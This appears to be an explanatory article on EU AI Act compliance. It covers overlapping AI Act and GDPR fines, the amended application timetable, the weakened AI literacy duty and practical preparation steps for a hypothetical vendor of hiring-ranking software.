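The ranking software processes applicants' personal data, so a single failure could breach both the Act and the GDPR. The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €80 million, on top of the Act's second-tier maximum of €60 million.

Under Article 99(7)(c), an authority that fines a company under the Act should consider whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct under a different law. The provision does not rule out a second fine or require the authority to deduct the first one. It also does not bind a data protection authority that acts second, so the order of the two cases could affect the total amount of the fines.

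The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets an outer limit by forbidding a second punishment for the same offence. In *bpost* (C‑117/20), the Court of Justice still allowed two sets of proceedings over the same conduct if clear rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and the combined penalties are proportionate. A company facing both authorities should therefore tell each about the other case early. The limit also matters when market surveillance authorities in several countries pursue the vendor for one defect, since Article 99(7)(b) likewise only requires them to consider earlier fines.

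### Penalty rules before powers

The bans began to apply in February 2025 and Article 99, which sets the fines, in August 2025. The provisions on market surveillance did not apply until 2 August 2026, which the European Commission gives as the start of enforcement. For a year, the Act set maximum fines while the authorities lacked most of the powers they needed to investigate a case.

Fines under Article 99 also depend on national law. Houthoff's *AI Act* (2025), a client note from a Dutch law firm, explains that national implementing legislation determines whether a regulator or a court imposes them. Where a state passed that legislation late, as Germany did in July 2026, a company has a strong argument that nobody can fine it for conduct that ended before then. The argument does not help a company that continued a banned practice afterwards.

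In December 2026 authorities can fine companies for engaging in banned practices, breaching the transparency duties or supplying misleading information, and the Commission can fine model developers. Nobody can yet fine the vendor of the ranking software for neglecting its training data, because the high-risk requirements do not apply to that software until December 2027.

Fines from national authorities may take longer to become public than those from the AI Office, which must publish its decisions. Article 99 only requires member states to report their fines, and any related court cases, to the Commission once a year. The Commission's review of the Act, due by August 2028, must cover the fines that member states have imposed.

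## When do the rules apply, and how are companies advised to prepare?

As of December 2026, most of the Act applies. The main exception is the requirements for high-risk systems, which will apply to hiring software and other Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Since March 2024, Feiler and his co-authors have advised companies to begin by finding out which AI systems they have, and the postponement of the high-risk requirements has barely changed that advice.

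### The timetable in 2024 and now

The middle column gives the dates from the July 2024 article that Feiler co-signed for Baker McKenzie. The right-hand column takes account of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duty | July 2024 article | In force now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
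| Ban on "nudification" systems and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Not yet in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025, weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| General application | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
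| Machine-readable marking of AI output | 2 August 2026 (general date) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Provisions without their own start date apply from the general application date in August 2026. These include the transparency duties in Article 50. The July 2024 article listed only high-risk systems and sandboxes under that date, and the dates for both have since changed. A company relying on that list could conclude that nothing new began in August 2026. The law firm COBALT (2026) warned against forgetting the transparency duties, which started on schedule.

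One of those duties requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, for instance through a watermark or metadata. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had four more months to comply. Jarovsky (2026) pointed out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this period ended on the day the new ban began.

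A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. In May 2026 Feiler and his co-authors gave such apps as their example of what the new ban would cover. The ban also covers companies that offer a general image generator if users can reliably produce such images without significant technical changes and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it. A company that only uses a generator breaks the ban only if it does so to make such images. The European Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban took effect on 2 December. A week earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

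Regulatory sandboxes are programmes in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every member state must have at least one running by August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises.

### Why the high-risk rules moved

Companies were supposed to use technical standards and official guidance to prepare for the high-risk rules, but both were late. According to the July 2024 article, the Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. In May 2026 Feiler and his co-authors were still calling guidance on high-risk systems "much-anticipated". With many national authorities also late, the legislature concluded in the amendment's recitals that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs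 too much.

In July 2025, Greenberg Traurig's *EU AI Act* (2025) told the law firm's clients that the Commission planned no postponement. The Commission proposed one four months later, on 19 November 2025. It wanted the start date of the rules to depend on its own decision that enough standards and guidance were available. Annex III systems would have had to comply six months after that decision, or by 2 December 2027 at the latest, and Annex I systems twelve months after it, or by 2 August 2028 at the latest.

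Under that plan, a company could have learned its deadline only six months in advance. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected from member states, Ireland asked for fixed extensions to give everyone legal certainty. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law has fixed dates. They are the latest dates that the Commission's proposal allowed, and they give Annex III systems 16 extra months and Annex I systems 12.

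Parliament and Council reached their deal on 7 May 2026. In an article published that month through Baker McKenzie, Feiler and his co-authors expected the delay to leave enough time for both the Commission's guidance and the standards. They also correctly predicted that the amendment would appear in the Official Journal at the end of July, "just in time before the original 2 August deadline". It appeared on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply to hiring software.

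Their other expectation, that standards and guidance will be ready before the high-risk rules apply, is less certain. A recital asks the Commission to have them in place "in due time", but the rules will start on the fixed dates even if it doesn't.

### The risk matrix and AI literacy

In February 2025, in another article for Baker McKenzie, Feiler and his co-authors plotted the first two duties under the Act on a risk matrix, which companies often use to decide which risks to deal with first. They rated the bans as severe but limited in scope, because most organisations are unlikely to use a banned system. They rated AI literacy as wide in scope, because it applies to any company whose staff use a chatbot or that licenses AI software for its back office. In the running example, the literacy duty would apply to the retailer because its recruiters use the ranking software, but an accountant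 drafting emails with a chatbot would also be enough.

This is still a useful way to set priorities, but companies that offer image generators should now take the bans more seriously than most companies had to in February 2025.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has become weaker. It originally required companies to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislature considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some companies and especially burdensome for small ones. A retailer that gave its recruiters the ranking software without any instruction would still breach Article 4.

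The February 2025 article recommends a literacy programme that suits the company's role and fits its existing AI training and policies. It also connects literacy with human oversight, because Article 14 requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand what it can and cannot do. The retailer should therefore teach its recruiters when the ranking tends to go wrong, while the accountant mainly needs to know that a chatbot can invent facts.

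For more practical advice, the article refers to a post by Takhar and Allgrove (2024) in *brAIn Teasers*. They advise companies to assess what their staff already know, supplement training with written policies and pop-up reminders, and keep records of all these steps. They also argue that the duty extends to people affected by AI, such as the rejected applicants. That goes too far, because Article 4 covers staff and others who operate or use AI on the company's behalf. Affected persons appear in a recital, which can't create a duty, though it can help to interpret one.

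Feiler and his co-authors expected authorities to focus at first on preventing harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If they are right, an authority is more likely to examine the retailer's training after a complaint about discrimination than to open a case about training alone. An Irish commissioner similarly said that poor AI literacy would probably count as an aggravating factor in a wider case, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) attributes much the same view to the Commission. They all made these predictions before enforcement began.

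### The recommended steps

For "specific recommendations", the July 2024 article refers readers to a "previous post". This is most likely Baker McKenzie's *EU AI Act finally adopted* (2024), which Feiler co-signed in March 2024 on the day Parliament approved the Act. It tells companies to work out first which of their AI systems the Act covers and which risk class each belongs to. Seven recommendations follow, here with examples from the vendor and the retailer:

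1. Audit the AI that the company develops, uses and buys. The retailer might discover that one of its branches already ranks applicants with a general chatbot.
2. Decide on principles and "redlines", including ethical limits that go beyond the law. The vendor could rule out any analysis of applicants' faces or voices.
3. Review existing risk controls and add to them where necessary, for the whole company and for each product. The vendor could test every new release for age bias.
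4. Decide who is responsible for each AI risk. At the retailer this might be the head of recruitment, with support from the legal department.
5. Check suppliers more carefully, including those that use generative AI to produce what they deliver. A recruitment agency that writes its candidate reports with a chatbot would be one example.
6. Update contract templates. The retailer could require the vendor to announce every change to the ranking model.
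7. Keep following new laws, guidance and standards, and adjust the programme to them.

The advice still holds because hardly any of it depends on a date. But it is so general that a company could follow all seven steps without learning how to carry out a conformity assessment or how much technical documentation is enough.

Baker McKenzie's 2025 *AI-Alert* for Austrian employers is more useful to the retailer. It says that before using high-risk software, an employer should appoint a trained person with authority to correct the software's results, check that the data it enters is representative, and inform the works council and the affected employees. The alert adds that the employer needs an agreement with the works council if the software can monitor employees or processes their personal data. That requirement comes from Austrian labour law, so the postponement doesn't affect it. The alert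 names no authors, so its advice can't be attributed to Feiler personally.

Nor can the firm's August 2025 notice for developers of general-purpose models. Méndez (2025) and a London colleague signed it, and Feiler did not.

### The vendor's position in December 2026

The vendor of the ranking software already has to comply with the bans and support its employees' AI literacy. The transparency duties cover any chatbot it offers applicants, and if the software drafts rejection letters, the vendor must mark the text in a machine-readable way. A tool that only puts CVs into a uniform layout probably needs no marking, because Article 50 exempts systems that do not substantially alter their input. Data protection and equality law apply as before.

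The high-risk requirements do not bind the vendor yet, and the rule that classifies hiring software as high-risk has also been postponed. A rejected applicant therefore probably can't demand an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027 either, even though no later date was set for that article.

By 2 December 2027 the vendor has to finish this work for any new version of its software. Several tasks take time or depend on other companies:

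- The vendor must agree in writing with the language model's developer on the information, technical access and help it will receive. A small vendor has little bargaining power here and should ask early.
- It has to examine its training data for bias. Since July 2026 the new Article 4a has allowed it to use sensitive data for this, such as information on applicants' health or ethnic origin, if other data would not work and it meets strict conditions. The legislature deliberately made this possible before the high-risk rules apply. Age is not sensitive data in this sense, so the vendor doesn't need Article 4a to test for age bias.
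- It needs a plan for monitoring the software after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this by 2 September 2027, only three months before the deadline.
- If it wants to use a sandbox, it may have to wait until August 2027 for a place, which leaves four months to test the software and correct it.

Vendors that are SMEs or small mid-caps may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide, for their technical documentation. SMEs may also simplify parts of their quality management system, but only if they have no partner or linked companies.

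Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. According to a recital, one lawful sale is enough, so a vendor that sells a version to a single customer in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to others after the deadline. The Act's bans still apply to such systems, and those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

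Feiler and his co-authors mentioned this exemption in March 2024 but left it out of their July timetable. It is valuable for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but it will probably not last long for the ranking software, because replacing the underlying language model would very likely be a significant change. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new applications also counts. The vendor should keep a dated record of each version and its first sale.

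### Preparing early or waiting for the standards

The longer version of Baker McKenzie's July 2024 article tells companies that "now is the time to get started" on a risk assessment, and carries a notice that it may qualify as "Attorney Advertising". Law firms sell this work, and a client who starts early usually pays for more of it. None of the articles Feiler co-signed explains which tasks a company could safely postpone. The May 2026 article is more restrained than the others and only advises businesses to keep following the amendments.

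There is a good case for waiting. If the vendor designs its own tests for accuracy and bias now, it may have to redo them once the standards are available. A company that hurried to meet the August 2026 deadline spent its money up to 16 months earlier than necessary. Companies that bought expensive literacy training for February 2025 prepared for a duty that authorities could not enforce for 18 months and that the legislature then weakened. Because the vendor assesses its own software, it also has less reason to hurry than a manufacturer that has to queue for a notified body.

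But official guidance may arrive too late to be of much use. The Commission confirmed its approval of the code of practice for general-purpose models on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began, although developers had seen the final text some weeks earlier.

A second postponement is possible. Feiler and his co-authors saw a trend of extended deadlines that included Colorado's pause in enforcing its own AI law. The first postponement took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a second one by about the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the December date. If it hasn't done so by then, the vendor should assume that the December date will hold.

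Much of the work doesn't depend on standards. The vendor can already classify its products, negotiate with the model's developer and record where its training data comes from. Tracing the data gets harder as employees leave and data sets change. Testing for age bias is worthwhile now because a rejected applicant can already sue the retailer under equality law. The retailer may also ask about compliance before it signs a contract that runs beyond December 2027.

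The vendor can reasonably wait for the relevant standards before choosing final accuracy thresholds and writing the full technical documentation, but it should set a deadline, perhaps the summer of 2027. If the standards are still missing then, it will have to choose its own methods and record its reasons, which will be its main defence if an authority later disagrees.
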